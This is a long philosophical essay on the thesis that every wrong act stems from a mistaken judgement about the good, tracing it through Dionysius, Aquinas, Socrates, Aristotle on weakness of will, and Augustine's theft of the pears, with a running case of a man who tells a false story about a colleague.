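# Does harmful action always come from a mistaken judgement about the good?

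## What the claim says and what it leaves open

*On the Divine Names*, written around the year 500 by an unidentified Christian Platonist whom scholars call Pseudo-Dionysius, says that no one acts intending what is bad. More than seven centuries later, Thomas Aquinas quotes this in *Malice as a Cause of Sin*, part of his *Summa theologiae*, as an objection to the view that people can do wrong on purpose.

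Many philosophers have treated it as an axiom that whatever people will, they will because something about it seems good to them. Modern philosophers call this thesis the guise of the good, after a Latin formula that Francesco Orsi quotes in *The Guise of the Good*. People easily confuse it with a stronger thesis that often accompanies it, that every wrong act results from a mistaken judgement about what is good. On the stronger view, a wrongdoer always lacks some piece of understanding, and anyone who could supply it would stop him.

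Rohstock notes in *How Evil Happens to Be* that *kakon*, the Greek word translated as "bad", can mean "evil", as of an atrocity, or merely "bad", as of a paper that did not turn out well. Dionysius's saying is easy to accept about the paper, since hardly anyone sets out to write a poor one, but it is harder to accept about the atrocity.

### Good, apparent good and intention

"Good" in the axiom means worth having or doing in some way, not necessarily morally good. Orsi treats the word as a stand-in for more specific terms, including the beneficial, the agreeable, the beautiful, the morally right and the lesser evil. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, illustrates the point with psychopaths and amoralists, who may care nothing for morality and still pursue what they think good. So a thief who steals for the money is not a counterexample to the axiom. The axiom also allows people to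 have different ultimate aims, unlike psychological hedonism, on which everyone ultimately pursues pleasure. The agent need only see something good in the act, and may still think it bad on balance.

The claim also concerns the apparent good, meaning whatever seems good to the agent. Aquinas argues in *The Objects of the Will* that the will follows what a person apprehends, so a thing need not really be good to attract the will. He cites Aristotle, who says the end is "a good, or an apparent good". An apparent good can also be a real one. For example, the money that seems good to a thief is good to a limited extent.

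A person can see good in an act while doing it and still be mistaken about it in several ways. Orsi describes going to the medicine cabinet for eye drops because his eyes are tired. If he picks up an irritating saline solution by accident, he makes a mistake of fact. If he decides on a powerful antibiotic and prefers to ignore its side effects, he makes a mistake of practical reason, because he has the facts but weighs them badly.

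A person intends his goal and the means he chooses to reach it, and merely foresees whatever else he expects to follow. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life intends to remove the leg. She foresees the pain of the recovery but would spare the patient that pain if she could.

Taken literally, Dionysius's saying that no one intends what is bad is false, because a surgeon who amputates a leg intends its loss, which is bad for the patient. The narrower version worth arguing about is that no one intends something bad because it is bad. Aquinas reads the saying this way, and answers that people accept what is bad for the sake of some good they want.

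### Harm, wrong and a false rumour

The surgeon also shows why the question should be about wrongdoing rather than harm. Harming someone means leaving her worse off in some respect, while doing wrong means doing what one ought not to do. The surgeon harms her patient without doing wrong, and the harm does not come from a mistaken judgement. A careful driver who runs over someone he had no way of seeing also does no wrong, although the harm he does comes from an error of fact. Aquinas gives a similar example of an archer who takes proper precautions but kills a passer-by he did not know was there. Telling a malicious story that nobody believes, by contrast, is wrong even though it may harm no one.

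Not all harm comes from a mistaken judgement about the good. A surgeon who cuts a patient to heal him does harm without making that mistake. The dispute is about wrongs that a person chooses to commit, knowing what he is doing.

One case will serve throughout. A man tells his manager that a colleague has been taking money from clients. The story is false. She loses her job, and nobody else in the trade will hire her. What went on in him could have been any of the following:

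- In the mistaken version he believes the story and thinks the manager ought to know.
- In the furious version she humiliated him in a meeting an hour ago. He knows the story is false, and out it comes.
- In the ambitious version he wants her job. He knows that the story is false and that telling it is wrong, thinks it over for a week, and tells it.
- In the weak version he judges that he should keep silent, and goes on judging so. He is calm. He simply does not keep silent.
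- In the perverse version he has no use for her job and no grudge against her. He does it because it is wrong.

If the mistaken man took reasonable trouble to check, his case is like the driver's. If he did not, he did wrong through carelessness, but this is still not the kind of wrongdoing that makes the dispute interesting, because he never meant to lie.

### Four claims

At least four separate claims pass under the idea that wrongdoers act for the good as they see it:

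1. The axiom: whatever people will, they will as good in some respect.
2. The best-judgement claim: people do what they judge best here and now.
3. The accompanying-error claim: an error about the good accompanies every wrong act.
4. The error thesis: every wrong act results from such an error.

The axiom does not entail the best-judgement claim. The man with the rumour can see some good in speaking (he might get the job) and some good in silence (she keeps her living, and he keeps a clear conscience). Aquinas observes that the will can go either way between opposites such as speaking and keeping silent, because each can appear good. The axiom therefore holds whichever he does. If he judges silence better but speaks anyway to get the job, he still acts for something he sees as good, even though he doesn't do what he judged best.

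Tenenbaum similarly distinguishes the axiom from the American philosopher Donald Davidson's principle that a person who judges x better than y also wants x more than y. Davidson's principle ties the strength of a desire to a ranking, whereas the axiom sets only a minimum that every desire must meet. The principle doesn't imply the axiom either, because it doesn't cover the case of a person who wants something without having any view of its worth.

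Even Aquinas moves quickly from the claim that a wrongdoer sees his act as good to the claim that he does not judge it better to abstain. In *Whether there is free choice in beasts*, an article of his disputed questions *On Truth*, he argues that desire never runs contrary to a person's judgement about this particular act, here and now. His example is a man who knows that fornication is bad in general but judges this act of it good for himself at the moment. He ends the argument with a saying of Dionysius. The example shows that the man sees the act as good, but it would take a further premise, which the saying cannot supply, to show that he does not also judge at that moment that he would do better to abstain.

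If we add the premise that a wrong act is never really the best thing to do, the best-judgement claim implies that every wrongdoer has misjudged what is best. He did what he judged best, and because the act was wrong, that judgement was false. But the added premise is open to dispute. Someone who thinks that lying is sometimes the best thing for the liar to do, all things considered, can accept the best-judgement claim and see no error in the ambitious man.

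Caulfield (1951), in *Practical Ignorance in Moral Actions*, argues that the axiom produces the same result by itself, because the will pursues only what reason presents as good, and so nobody wills something evil without some error of reason. The ambitious man is a difficulty for this argument, because the good he sees in the job is really there. Caulfield's fuller account is that the wrongdoer mistakes something good in one respect for something good outright. That may well describe the ambitious man, but it concerns his verdict on the whole act, and the axiom doesn't require anyone to reach such a verdict.

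### An error that accompanies and an error that causes

The error thesis implies that an error is present in every wrong act. The reverse does not follow, because an error could be present in every wrong act without causing it. Aristotle, whom Caulfield quotes on this, distinguishes acting *by reason of* ignorance from acting *in* ignorance. A man who is drunk or in a rage acts in ignorance, since he does not know what he is doing, but the drink or the rage causes the act.

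In *Of The Causes Of Sin, In Particular*, Aquinas distinguishes sinning through ignorance from sinning in ignorance by asking whether the person would still have acted without the error. A man who knows that killing one's father is wrong, and knows that this man is his father, has the knowledge he needs to hold back. If he lacks either piece of knowledge, he may kill. But if he would have struck even had he recognised his father, his ignorance did not cause the sin, so he sinned in ignorance but not through it.

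The case is harder when a bad will produces the error. In *Whether ignorance causes involuntariness?* Aquinas describes people who wish not to know, so that they will have an excuse or will not have to stop. Suppose the man with the rumour could check the client accounts but deliberately leaves them shut because he would like the story to be true, and after a few days he believes it. His belief passes the test, since he would not have spoken had he known the truth, but his own wish produced that belief. A defender of the error thesis can reply that the telling still resulted from an error. But leaving the accounts shut was also wrong, and the thesis covers every wrong act, so the defender must find a second error that explains it.

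Caulfield holds that every wrongdoer is ignorant in some way, but that the ignorance is an effect of the sin and not its cause. On his account, reason has to consider the sides of a thing one at a time. When the will takes pleasure in a good side, it keeps reason's attention there, and reason stops considering the bad sides. This position is coherent, whether or not it is true of everyone, and it accepts the accompanying-error claim while rejecting the error thesis.

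### Which versions fit which claims

The table takes each version as described above, before anyone tries to explain it away.

| Version | Axiom | Best-judgement claim | Accompanying-error claim | Error thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Furious | fits | fits, if anger changes what he judges best at that moment | fits, if anger hides from him that this act is wrong | fits only if he would have held back had he seen it |
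| Ambitious | fits | fits, if he judges the job worth the wrong | fits only if that judgement is an error | fits only if the error produces the choice |
| Weak | fits, if he sees some good in speaking | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit |
| Perverse | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit |

The mistaken man is wrong about what she did with the money, which is an error of fact. That error leads him to think that telling the manager is worth doing, so he is also wrong about the good.

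Two of the conditions for the furious and the ambitious man correspond to kinds of ignorance that Aquinas distinguishes in *Malice as a Cause of Sin*. Someone carried away by passion may know that slander is wrong but not realize in the moment that this particular slander is wrong. Someone who coolly chooses the wrong knows both, but according to Aquinas he doesn't know that this bad thing is not worth putting up with for the sake of that good one. Much of the argument over whether people do wrong knowingly is about whether this slight ignorance counts as an error about the good. The ambitious man fits the accompanying-error claim only if it does, rather than being another name for wanting the job too much.

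The weak man fits the axiom, since he might enjoy having something to tell. He is a counterexample to the other three claims, because his judgement was sound and he acted against it. Anyone who wants to keep those claims has to say that he changed his mind just as he began to speak, or that he had never fully decided.

Intellectualism, one of the two opposing camps, is the view that choice follows the intellect's judgement about what to do. An intellectualist will therefore look for a fault in the weak man's judgement at the moment he spoke.

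Voluntarism is the view that the will can refuse what the intellect judges best, even without error or passion. A voluntarist can therefore accept that a weak-willed man knows which action is better and still chooses the worse one.

Even if the will can reject the best option, a person may still need to see some good in the option he chooses. A voluntarist who thinks so will keep the axiom and answer the case of the perverse man as an intellectualist would, by insisting that the man must have seen some good in what he did.

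## Ignorance and weakness of will in Socrates and Aristotle

Philosophers usually trace the error thesis to Socrates, who wrote nothing himself but is the main speaker in most of his student Plato's dialogues. Two of those dialogues contain arguments for something like this thesis. But both arguments are about what is bad for the person who acts, and many wrongs are mainly bad for someone else.

### Wanting what one knows to be bad

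In Plato's *Meno*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1924, a visitor named Meno proposes that virtue is the desire for honourable things together with the ability to get them. Socrates asks whether everyone doesn't desire good things anyway. Meno thinks not. Some people want bad things because they take them for good, he says, and others want them while recognising that they are bad. Socrates then argues that people of the second kind do not exist:

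1. To desire a thing is to want to have it.
2. Anyone who desires a bad thing either thinks it benefits the person who gets it or knows that it harms him.
3. Those who think it a benefit do not know that it is bad. What they desire is the good thing they suppose it to be.
4. Those who know that it harms whoever gets it know that it will harm them.
5. Harm makes people miserable in proportion to its size, and miserable people are unfortunate.
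6. Nobody wants to be miserable and unfortunate.
7. So nobody desires bad things knowing them to be bad.

The argument depends on taking "bad" to mean harmful to the person who gets the thing, because otherwise step 4 fails. The ambitious man with the rumour knows that telling it is bad in the sense that it is wrong and will ruin his colleague, but he expects to do well out of it himself. The argument applies to him only if Socrates adds that doing wrong harms the wrongdoer, a claim Plato has him defend in other dialogues but not at this point.

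There is also a gap between steps 6 and 7, because a person can want something without wanting everything he knows will come with it. Someone who orders a fourth drink may want the drink and know that he will feel ill tomorrow, without wanting to feel ill. His choice is consistent with the axiom, since he sees some good in drinking. But Socrates' conclusion is stronger than the axiom and rules out this case, so Socrates needs a reason to think that nobody chooses a thing while knowing that its harm outweighs its good.

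### A mistake of measurement

Socrates offers one in Plato's *Protagoras*, also in Lamb's 1924 translation, while speaking to Protagoras, a famous sophist, or paid teacher. Socrates says most people think of knowledge as a slave that anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. They believe many people know what is best and are able to do it, but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. This is weakness of will, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes as acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgement.

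Socrates begins by asking why anyone calls the pleasures of food, drink and sex bad. He thinks most people would point to the disease and poverty that follow, and would call those bad because they are painful. People call military training and surgery good, although they hurt, because they lead to health, safety and wealth, and so to pleasure or relief from pain. If nobody can name any other standard, then "pleasant" and "good" mean the same thing, as do "painful" and "bad".

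Socrates then replaces "pleasure" with "the good", so that "he does what is bad, knowing it to be bad, because pleasure overcomes him" becomes "because the good overcomes him". He imagines a rude questioner laughing at this and asking whether the good was worth the bad. It can't have been, or the man would not have gone wrong. On a scale of pleasure and pain, the good can fail to be worth the bad only if it is smaller. So to be overcome by pleasure is to accept a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good.

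Socrates explains this bad choice by comparing it with eyesight. An object looks larger up close than from far away, and he thinks pleasures and pains mislead people in the same way.

Plato gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the explanation. Suppose a drink at eight in the evening brings 3 units of pleasure, and the hangover at eight the next morning brings 10 units of pain. Suppose also that the apparent size of each is its true size divided by (1 + distance), where distance is measured in four-hour steps. When the glass is in front of the man, the pleasure is at distance 0 and looks like 3. The hangover is three steps away and looks like 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5.

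| When he compares them | Pleasure of the drink | Pain of the hangover | How drinking looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve hours before the drink | 0.75 | 1.4 | worse, by about 0.7 |
| With the glass in front of him | 3 | 2.5 | better, by 0.5 |
| Measured correctly | 3 | 10 | worse, by 7 |

In the morning he resolves not to drink, in the evening he drinks, and the next day he is sorry. Most people would say that he knew better and gave in. On Socrates' account he did what looked best to him at the time, and his estimate at eight in the evening was wrong. (The change of mind depends on the rule chosen. If every pleasure and pain halved in apparent size with each four-hour step, the drink would have looked better in the morning too, and he would never have resolved against it.)

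The cure is an art of measurement that corrects for distance. Plato has Socrates conclude that being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree", and tease people for refusing to pay the sophists who claim to treat it. Socrates explains cowardice the same way, saying that cowards avoid battle because they don't know what they should really fear. He also states the best-judgement claim outright, saying that nobody who knows or even believes he could be doing something better does the worse thing instead. Since belief is enough, he isn't relying on an unusually demanding idea of knowledge.

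The swap of names works only if pleasure is the only good. Protagoras at first thinks it safer to say that some pleasant things are not good. Scholars disagree about whether Socrates himself believes that pleasure is the only good. Wilburn reads the argument as ad hominem, meaning that it starts from what the other side accepts, and attributes the hedonism to both the majority and Protagoras. If that is right, the argument shows only that hedonists cannot explain bad choices as victories of pleasure over knowledge. Someone who values honesty for its own sake could still say, without absurdity, that pleasure overcame his judgement.

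Even hedonists could resist the argument, because it also assumes that people pursue whatever they currently judge to be the larger good. Socrates tells them that they must take the course on which the pleasures outweigh the pains. This is sensible advice for a hedonist, but the majority deny that it describes what people do. A person looking down a street knows that the far houses are as tall as the near ones, though they still look smaller. Similarly, a drinker could know that the hangover will outweigh the pleasure of the drink and still find the drink more attractive. Socrates thinks measurement would make the false appearance "ineffective", but whether it would depends on human psychology, and he cannot settle that by substituting "good" for "pleasant".

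Socrates would say that the weak man with the rumour must have revised his estimate as he spoke. He has less to say about the ambitious man, because he counts only the man's own pleasures and pains. If the man enjoys the job for twenty years and is never troubled by what he did, he measured correctly, even though he wronged her. In the *Protagoras* Socrates accepts the axiom and the best-judgement claim, but he derives the two claims about error from them only for acts that turn out badly for the person who does them.

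### Leontius and the corpses

Plato himself supplies a counterexample in the *Republic*, where Socrates tells a story about Leontius. Leontius is walking up from the port of Athens when he notices dead bodies at the place of execution. He wants to look at them but is also repelled by the idea. For a time he struggles and covers his eyes. Then the desire overcomes him, and he forces his eyes open, runs up to the bodies, calls his eyes wretches and tells them to take their fill of the "fair sight".

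Leontius is a very strong example for the majority, because he condemns what he is doing while he does it and is not misjudging a distant pain. A defender of the *Protagoras* could reply that at the moment he ran, looking had come to seem better to him, and that his curse was left over from his earlier view. That explanation looks forced, because he curses when he is already in front of the bodies.

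Plato uses the story of Leontius to show that anger is distinct from desire and can fight it. Socrates adds that a man whose desires prevail over his reason reviles himself, and his spirit (the part of the soul that gets angry) sides with his reason. As LibreTexts' *The Spirited Part of the Soul* explains, Socrates attributes Leontius's desire to look to the appetitive part, which cares only about its own satisfaction. Such an urge involves no estimate of the good, mistaken or otherwise, so teaching Leontius to measure would not remove it.

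Leontius is therefore evidence against the best-judgement claim. He is weaker evidence against the error thesis, since staring at corpses may be shameful without wronging anyone, though we can easily imagine someone uttering a slander in the same way. Defenders of the axiom can say that he saw some good in satisfying his curiosity, and his sarcasm about the sight doesn't rule that out.

### Aristotle on wish and the apparent good

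Aristotle, Plato's student, keeps the axiom and tries to explain how people come to be wrong about the good. He begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* by reporting the view that every action and pursuit aims at some good. His examples are medicine, which aims at health, shipbuilding, which aims at a ship, and strategy, which aims at victory.

Later Aristotle asks what people wish for, where a wish is a desire for an end and choice concerns the means to it. He answers that the true object of wish is the good, but that each person wishes for what appears good to him. This avoids a difficulty in each of the two obvious answers. If the object of wish is simply the good, then a man who chooses badly did not wish for what he pursued. If it is simply the apparent good, then nothing is by nature worth wishing for, only what seems good to each person. Aristotle compares the good man, who sees correctly what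 is worth having, to a healthy body, for which wholesome food is wholesome, while other things suit a sick one. Most errors, he thinks, come from pleasure, which appears good when it is not.

In the *Meno*, Socrates says that people who want a bad thing by mistake really desire the good. Aristotle instead holds that the bad man wishes for the thing as it appears to him, and that how it appears depends on his character.

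Aristotle also writes that every wicked man is ignorant of what he ought to do, and that errors of this kind make people unjust. This is the error thesis applied to wicked people, but Aristotle denies that their ignorance excuses them. The ignorance that earns pity and pardon concerns the particular circumstances, as when someone mistakes his own son for an enemy or thinks a sharp spear has a button on its point. The mistaken man, who believes his colleague has been stealing, might be excused in this way, but a man who thinks slander is a perfectly good way to get a job could not be, because people blame that kind of ignorance.

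Aristotle argues that if a person is somehow responsible for his character, he is also somehow responsible for what appears good to him. This is his reply to the objection that everyone pursues the apparent good and nobody controls how things appear to him. People become unjust by cheating and self-indulgent by spending their time drinking, and only a thoroughly senseless person fails to know that repeated acts form character. Once formed, a character may be impossible to undo. Someone who has made himself ill by ignoring his doctors cannot get well just by wishing to, and a man who has thrown a stone cannot call it back, although it was up to him whether to throw it. To the further objection that nature fixes how the end appears, Aristotle answers that virtue would then be no more voluntary than vice. In *Choice and Moral Responsibility in Nicomachean Ethics iii 1-5*, Bobzien says that one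 purpose of these chapters is to explain this responsibility for character.

Aristotle claims only that people are partly responsible for their characters, but even that is a problem for the thesis that every wrong act comes from a mistaken judgement about the good. If a man becomes unjust by cheating, he was cheating before he had the corrupt outlook that makes cheating look good, so that outlook cannot explain the acts that produced it. Upbringing might explain some of them, and weakness of will might explain others.

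### Knowing without using the knowledge

The Greek word for weakness of will, *akrasia*, literally means a lack of strength or power, and the encyclopedia article *Weakness of the Will* glosses it as deficient self-control. Aristotle's main discussion of it starts from Socrates, who denied that it occurs. In the Standard Ebooks edition of *Book VII*, Aristotle says that this denial "evidently conflicts with experience", and notes that the weak person doesn't think the act good until he feels the passion. He also rejects the compromise that passion can overcome opinion but never knowledge, because some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know. Calling the judgement an opinion therefore doesn't explain why passion overcomes it.

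His own explanation, in *Book 7*, of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, has several stages.

Aristotle starts by distinguishing two senses of "know". A person can have knowledge without using it, as a doctor knows anatomy while she is choosing a hat. He says it would be strange for someone to act against knowledge they are using, but not against knowledge they merely have.

Aristotle next points out that acting on knowledge takes both a universal premise and a particular one. A man may know that dry food is good for all humans, that he is human, and that food of a certain kind is dry. He still won't act on this knowledge if he doesn't know that the food in front of him is of that kind, or knows it but isn't attending to it.

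Aristotle then describes a condition in which a person has knowledge in one sense and lacks it in another. This is true of people who are asleep, mad, drunk or in the grip of strong passion, since anger and sexual desire visibly change the body. He says that weak-willed people talk like actors on a stage, so saying the right words does not prove that they have the knowledge in the full sense. Drunks can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, and beginners can string together the phrases of a subject they do not yet understand.

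Finally, Aristotle describes a person who holds a universal belief against tasting something. This person also believes that everything sweet is pleasant and that this thing is sweet, and the second of these beliefs is active. He also has an appetite for sweet things, which can move the parts of his body and carries him towards the food despite the prohibition. Aristotle observes that he is in a sense acting under the influence of reason, since his belief that sweet things are pleasant plays a part and doesn't itself contradict the prohibition. The appetite is what opposes right reason. Aristotle adds that animals cannot be weak-willed because they have no universal beliefs to act against.

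The furious man fits Aristotle's account well. He is thinking about what she did to him, not about the fact that he is slandering her. Aristotle would call the furious man weak only in a qualified sense, because he reserves the unqualified term for people who give in to bodily pleasures and pains. The weak man, who is calm, does not fit the account at all. No passion keeps him from using his knowledge, so Aristotle's comparison with drunkenness does not apply to him.

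### The weak person and the vicious one

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts the weak person with the intemperate one, who pursues the same pleasures on principle, thinking that he should always pursue the pleasure at hand. The weak person pursues it even though he thinks he should not.

That is why the weak man regrets what he did and the intemperate man does not. In *Book 7* Aristotle compares weakness to epilepsy, which comes and goes, and vice to chronic diseases such as consumption. He also says that weakness can be cured and vice cannot, though he raises a puzzle that suggests the reverse. A man who does wrong from conviction could be argued out of it, but the proverb "If water is choking you, what will you wash it down with?" applies to the weak man, who is already convinced of the right view and still does wrong.

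Aristotle holds that argument cannot correct the vicious man's mistake about the good. The end is the starting point in action, as hypotheses are in mathematics, and argument does not teach starting points in either. Virtue, whether natural or acquired by habit, gives a person the right view of the end, and vice destroys it. The weak man still has that view, which Aristotle calls the best thing in him. So a mistake about the good does explain the vicious man's wrong acts, as Socrates thought, but giving him information or teaching him to measure pleasures and pains would not correct it.

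### Whether Aristotle admits clear-eyed weakness

Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle thinks anyone can do wrong while fully aware, at that moment, that he should not be doing it.

The case that Aristotle agrees with Socrates rests on how he ends his explanation in Book 7. He says that the weak person, under the influence of passion, either lacks the last premise or has it only in the way a drunk reciting Empedocles has the verses. He then concedes that what Socrates wanted to establish seems to follow, because passion overcomes only knowledge of something perceived, not knowledge in the strict sense. On this reading, Aristotle preserves the everyday observation that people act against what they know, but agrees with Socrates about what happens in them when they do.

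Readers on the other side point to the comparison with vice. There Aristotle distinguishes weak people who are temporarily beside themselves from those who "have the reason but do not stand by it". He says the second group are worse because a weaker passion defeats them and they have deliberated beforehand, which does not sound like a description of sleepers. In another translation of *Book 7*, he says that the weak man, unlike the vicious man, knows the nature of his acts. The Greek word for "premise" in "last premise", *protasis*, can also mean a proposition, so the weak person might be failing to grasp the conclusion that he should not do this. He would then be aware of all the facts but fail to take the conclusion to heart.

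The first reading seems to fit the central explanation better. A man could deliberate at noon, reach the right conclusion and no longer grasp it at eight, and Aristotle could fairly say that he had the reason and did not stand by it. The passage about the two kinds of weak people shows that they need not have been ignorant beforehand, but it doesn't clearly show that any of them is using the knowledge as he acts. Still, Aristotle says only that acting against knowledge in use would be strange, which doesn't quite mean that it never happens.

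The dispute matters for the best-judgement claim. Aristotle clearly thinks that people act against their considered judgement. On the first reading, however, he thinks that they never act against a judgement that is fully active at that moment, and that some error or lapse accompanies every case of weakness of will. On the second, he rejects both the best-judgement claim and the accompanying-error claim.

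Aristotle does not hold the error thesis about weak-willed people on either reading. Appetite both suspends their knowledge and moves their bodies, so they act in ignorance but not because of it, like someone who is drunk or in a rage. He does accept the thesis about vicious people, whose mistaken view of what to aim for shapes their choices.

The ambitious man is neither weak nor wicked in Aristotle's sense. He has thought it over for a week, so passion has not carried him away, and he acts on his choice, whereas Aristotle's weak man acts against his. But he knows that he ought not to tell the story, and Aristotle holds that every wicked man is ignorant of what he ought to do. Aristotle could insist that the man only mouths the word "wrong", like the actor. Otherwise he needs another kind of wrongdoer, who sees that the act is wrong and calmly decides to do it. Aquinas later tried to describe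 such a person in largely Aristotelian terms.

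## Evil as a lack of good: Augustine and the stolen pears

Augustine of Hippo (354–430), a North African bishop who shaped most later Christian thinking about sin, gave the dispute its best-known example of someone who knowingly does wrong. In his sixteenth year he stole some pears that he didn't want. The theft puzzled him because he believed that everything that exists is good. If so, it is hard to say what someone who wants only to do wrong is seeking.

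### Evil as privation

As a young man, Augustine followed the Manichaeans, who taught that the world contains two opposed powers, one good and one evil. He later came to think that evil has no existence of its own. He explains why in Book XII of *City of God*, in chapters reprinted in an anthology as *Augustine on the Origin of Moral Evil*.

Augustine says that God exists in the fullest sense, so the only contrary of God is non-existence, and there can be no rival evil being. God made everything else out of nothing, and all of it is good, although some things are better than others and all of them can change or decay. What people call evil is damage to something good. Philosophers call the absence of a good that ought to be present a privation. Blindness is a privation because eyes ought to see, whereas nobody calls a stone blind for not seeing.

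On this view, evil depends on good. A fault harms a thing by taking away its integrity, beauty, welfare or virtue, so it can't harm something that has no good to lose. Nothing can therefore be wholly evil, though some things can be wholly good. Even a person with an evil will is good so far as he is a living, thinking being. Augustine also thinks people call many things bad only because they find them inconvenient. For example, they complain that fire burns, though they praise its light and cook with its heat.

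### From what evil is to what people want

Privation seems to support the axiom. The argument would go like this:

1. Whatever exists is good so far as it exists.
2. Evil is the lack of some good, so it is not itself a thing.
3. Whatever a person wants is a thing of some kind.
4. So whatever a person wants is good in some respect.
5. So people want things because of some good they see in them.

Step 3 is false, because people often want absences. A tired parent wants silence, and a debtor wants to owe nothing. People can also want harmful absences. A man who hates his neighbour can want him to lose his sight without supposing that blindness is a thing. In the perverse version of the rumour, the man likewise wants his story to lack the truth it ought to have.

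Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 either. Someone who slashes a painting uses a good knife and a healthy arm on a fine canvas, but he isn't after any of these goods. The axiom is about how an act appears to the person who does it, whereas steps 1 and 2 are about what exists.

Taliaferro and Knuths (2023), in *How Sinful Is Sin?*, defend the axiom and count Augustine among those who held it. They consider a hard case, a man who wants to end all human life, including his own, and who says only that he loves death. They argue that if death is annihilation, loving it is much like having nothing to love. But this argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "nothing", since the man wants a definite outcome, a world without people. Their other suggestions are better. He might think that life is not worth living, or want revenge on life itself, and either would give him an apparent good to aim at.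 These are guesses about his psychology, though, and Taliaferro and Knuths grant that they may not persuade everyone.

So even if evil is a lack of good, it doesn't follow that nobody can want that lack. Augustine seems to have wanted it when he stole the pears.

### The theft

Augustine tells the story of the stolen pears in *The Confessions*, as part of a long prayer. He was living at home in Thagaste, with no lessons to attend, while his father raised the money to send him to study in Carthage. A pear tree near the family's vineyard was heavy with fruit, though neither the colour nor the flavour was tempting. Late one night, after playing in the streets, he and some friends shook the tree and carried off great loads of pears. They ate a few and threw the rest to the pigs.

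He then rules out the usual explanations. He was neither hungry nor poor, he had plenty of better fruit, and he didn't want to enjoy what he took. He says he knew that stealing was wrong, because God has written that law in human hearts, and even a rich thief won't tolerate being robbed by a poor man. The boys enjoyed the theft all the more because it was forbidden. "It was foul, and I loved it," he writes, adding that he loved "not that for which I erred, but the error itself". "Error" translates the Latin *defectus*, which means a falling short, not a mistaken judgement, so he is saying that he loved a privation, or lack of good.

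This closely matches the perverse version of the rumour. The boy has no use for the pears and no grudge against their owner, and he steals because stealing is wrong.

But Augustine then argues that people don't behave like this. They do wrong for the sake of beautiful bodies, gold, honour, power, revenge or friendship. All of these are good in their way, and people go wrong by caring too much about them and neglecting higher goods. When people hear of a murder, they ask whether the killer wanted the victim's wife or estate, needed money, or was taking revenge. Nobody would believe that he killed just for the pleasure of killing.

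Augustine tests this on Catiline, a Roman aristocrat who plotted to seize power in 63 BC and had a reputation for pointless cruelty. Even the account that calls him gratuitously wicked says he had a reason, because he didn't want his hand or his spirit to grow slack through idleness. Augustine argues that Catiline kept in practice so that he could capture the city, win honours and wealth, and escape the law and his money troubles. He concludes that Catiline loved those things and not his crimes.

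This general account fits the ambitious man with the rumour very well, because the job is a real good and he wants it more than he should. But it is a weak argument that all crimes are like this. It shows only that listeners expect a motive, and a crime without one could still happen and baffle them all. Augustine's theft looks like such a crime. As he tells it, a boy who stole some bad pears is harder to understand than a man who tried to overthrow the Roman government.

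### What the boy might have wanted

Augustine next considers whether he was imitating God. He thinks every vice is a poor copy of something that properly belongs to God. Proud people imitate God's high position, ambitious people seek honour, cruel rulers want to be feared, and lazy people claim to want rest. Perhaps the theft was a copy of God's freedom. A prisoner might enjoy a crippled liberty by getting away with something forbidden, in a dim likeness of God's unlimited power.

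If this is right, then the boy did see some good in the theft, because freedom is good. He was also making a mistake, since stealing pears without being punished doesn't make anyone free. But he was not mistaken about whether stealing is wrong, because taking the pears could be an act of defiance only if he knew it was forbidden. Augustine puts all this as a question, then asks whether he could have liked what was unlawful only because it was unlawful.

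Augustine is later sure that he would not have stolen the pears alone, and he infers that he must also have loved his friends' company. He immediately takes this back, saying that he loved only the theft and that the company was nothing. Then he tries to combine the two views, saying that his pleasure was in the crime but that the company of his fellow sinners produced it. He remembers laughing at the thought of people who had no idea what the boys were doing and would have strongly disapproved. He also remembers the pressure to join in, writing that when friends say "let us do it", "we are ashamed not to be shameless". Earlier in the same book, he admits that he used to invent misdeeds so that his friends would not despise him for being innocent.

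The presence of his friends explains a good deal about Augustine's theft, but the fact that he would not have stolen alone doesn't show that he stole for the sake of their company. A nervous swimmer may go into the sea only when a lifeguard is on duty, but she doesn't swim for the lifeguard's company. Augustine's friends may have offered him approval, which would be a good he was pursuing, or they may only have given him the nerve to do what he already wanted.

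The two explanations are in some tension, since a boy who wants to prove that he answers to nobody should not care what his friends think. That may not be a serious problem, because many adolescents defy their parents but obey their friends. Augustine doesn't claim to have resolved this. At the end of the book he asks who can untie such a twisted knot, and says that he hates to look at it.

### Whether the story refutes the axiom

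Readers who think the story is compatible with the axiom take these later explanations as Augustine's considered answer. The outline in *Book Two*, a commentary on this part of the *Confessions*, labels the ordinary motives for crime "apparent motives" and the discussion that follows "genuine motives". In *On Evil*, Aquinas says that Augustine mainly wanted to go along with the others, have a new experience, or break a rule, and did not want the wrongness for its own sake.

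Scott MacDonald explains sin mainly by pride. According to *Pride and Preference*, Mann's (2006) reply to him, MacDonald holds that every sinner prefers a lesser good to a greater one and thereby claims the power to decide for himself what things are worth. MacDonald also argues that Augustine could not allow a sin that aims at no good, because Augustine's whole case against the Manichaeans depends on tracing sin to free choices of genuine goods.

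Mann thinks that Augustine meant what he first said and did sin for the sake of sinning. Someone who claims to decide what things are worth resembles a revolutionary, who wants new laws and sees nothing wrong in breaking the old ones. The young Augustine was more like a scofflaw, who breaks the law without trying to replace it. But unlike ordinary scofflaws, who expect some advantage and tell themselves that the law is unimportant, Augustine expected no advantage and thought that the law was God's. Mann adds that Augustine elsewhere denies that every sin is a sin of pride, since some people sin through ignorance or weakness.

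Mann also doubts that preferring a lesser good is what makes an act a sin. He imagines a man who devotes his life to the marches of John Philip Sousa while admitting that Mozart's music is better. This man knowingly chooses the lesser good but does nothing wrong.

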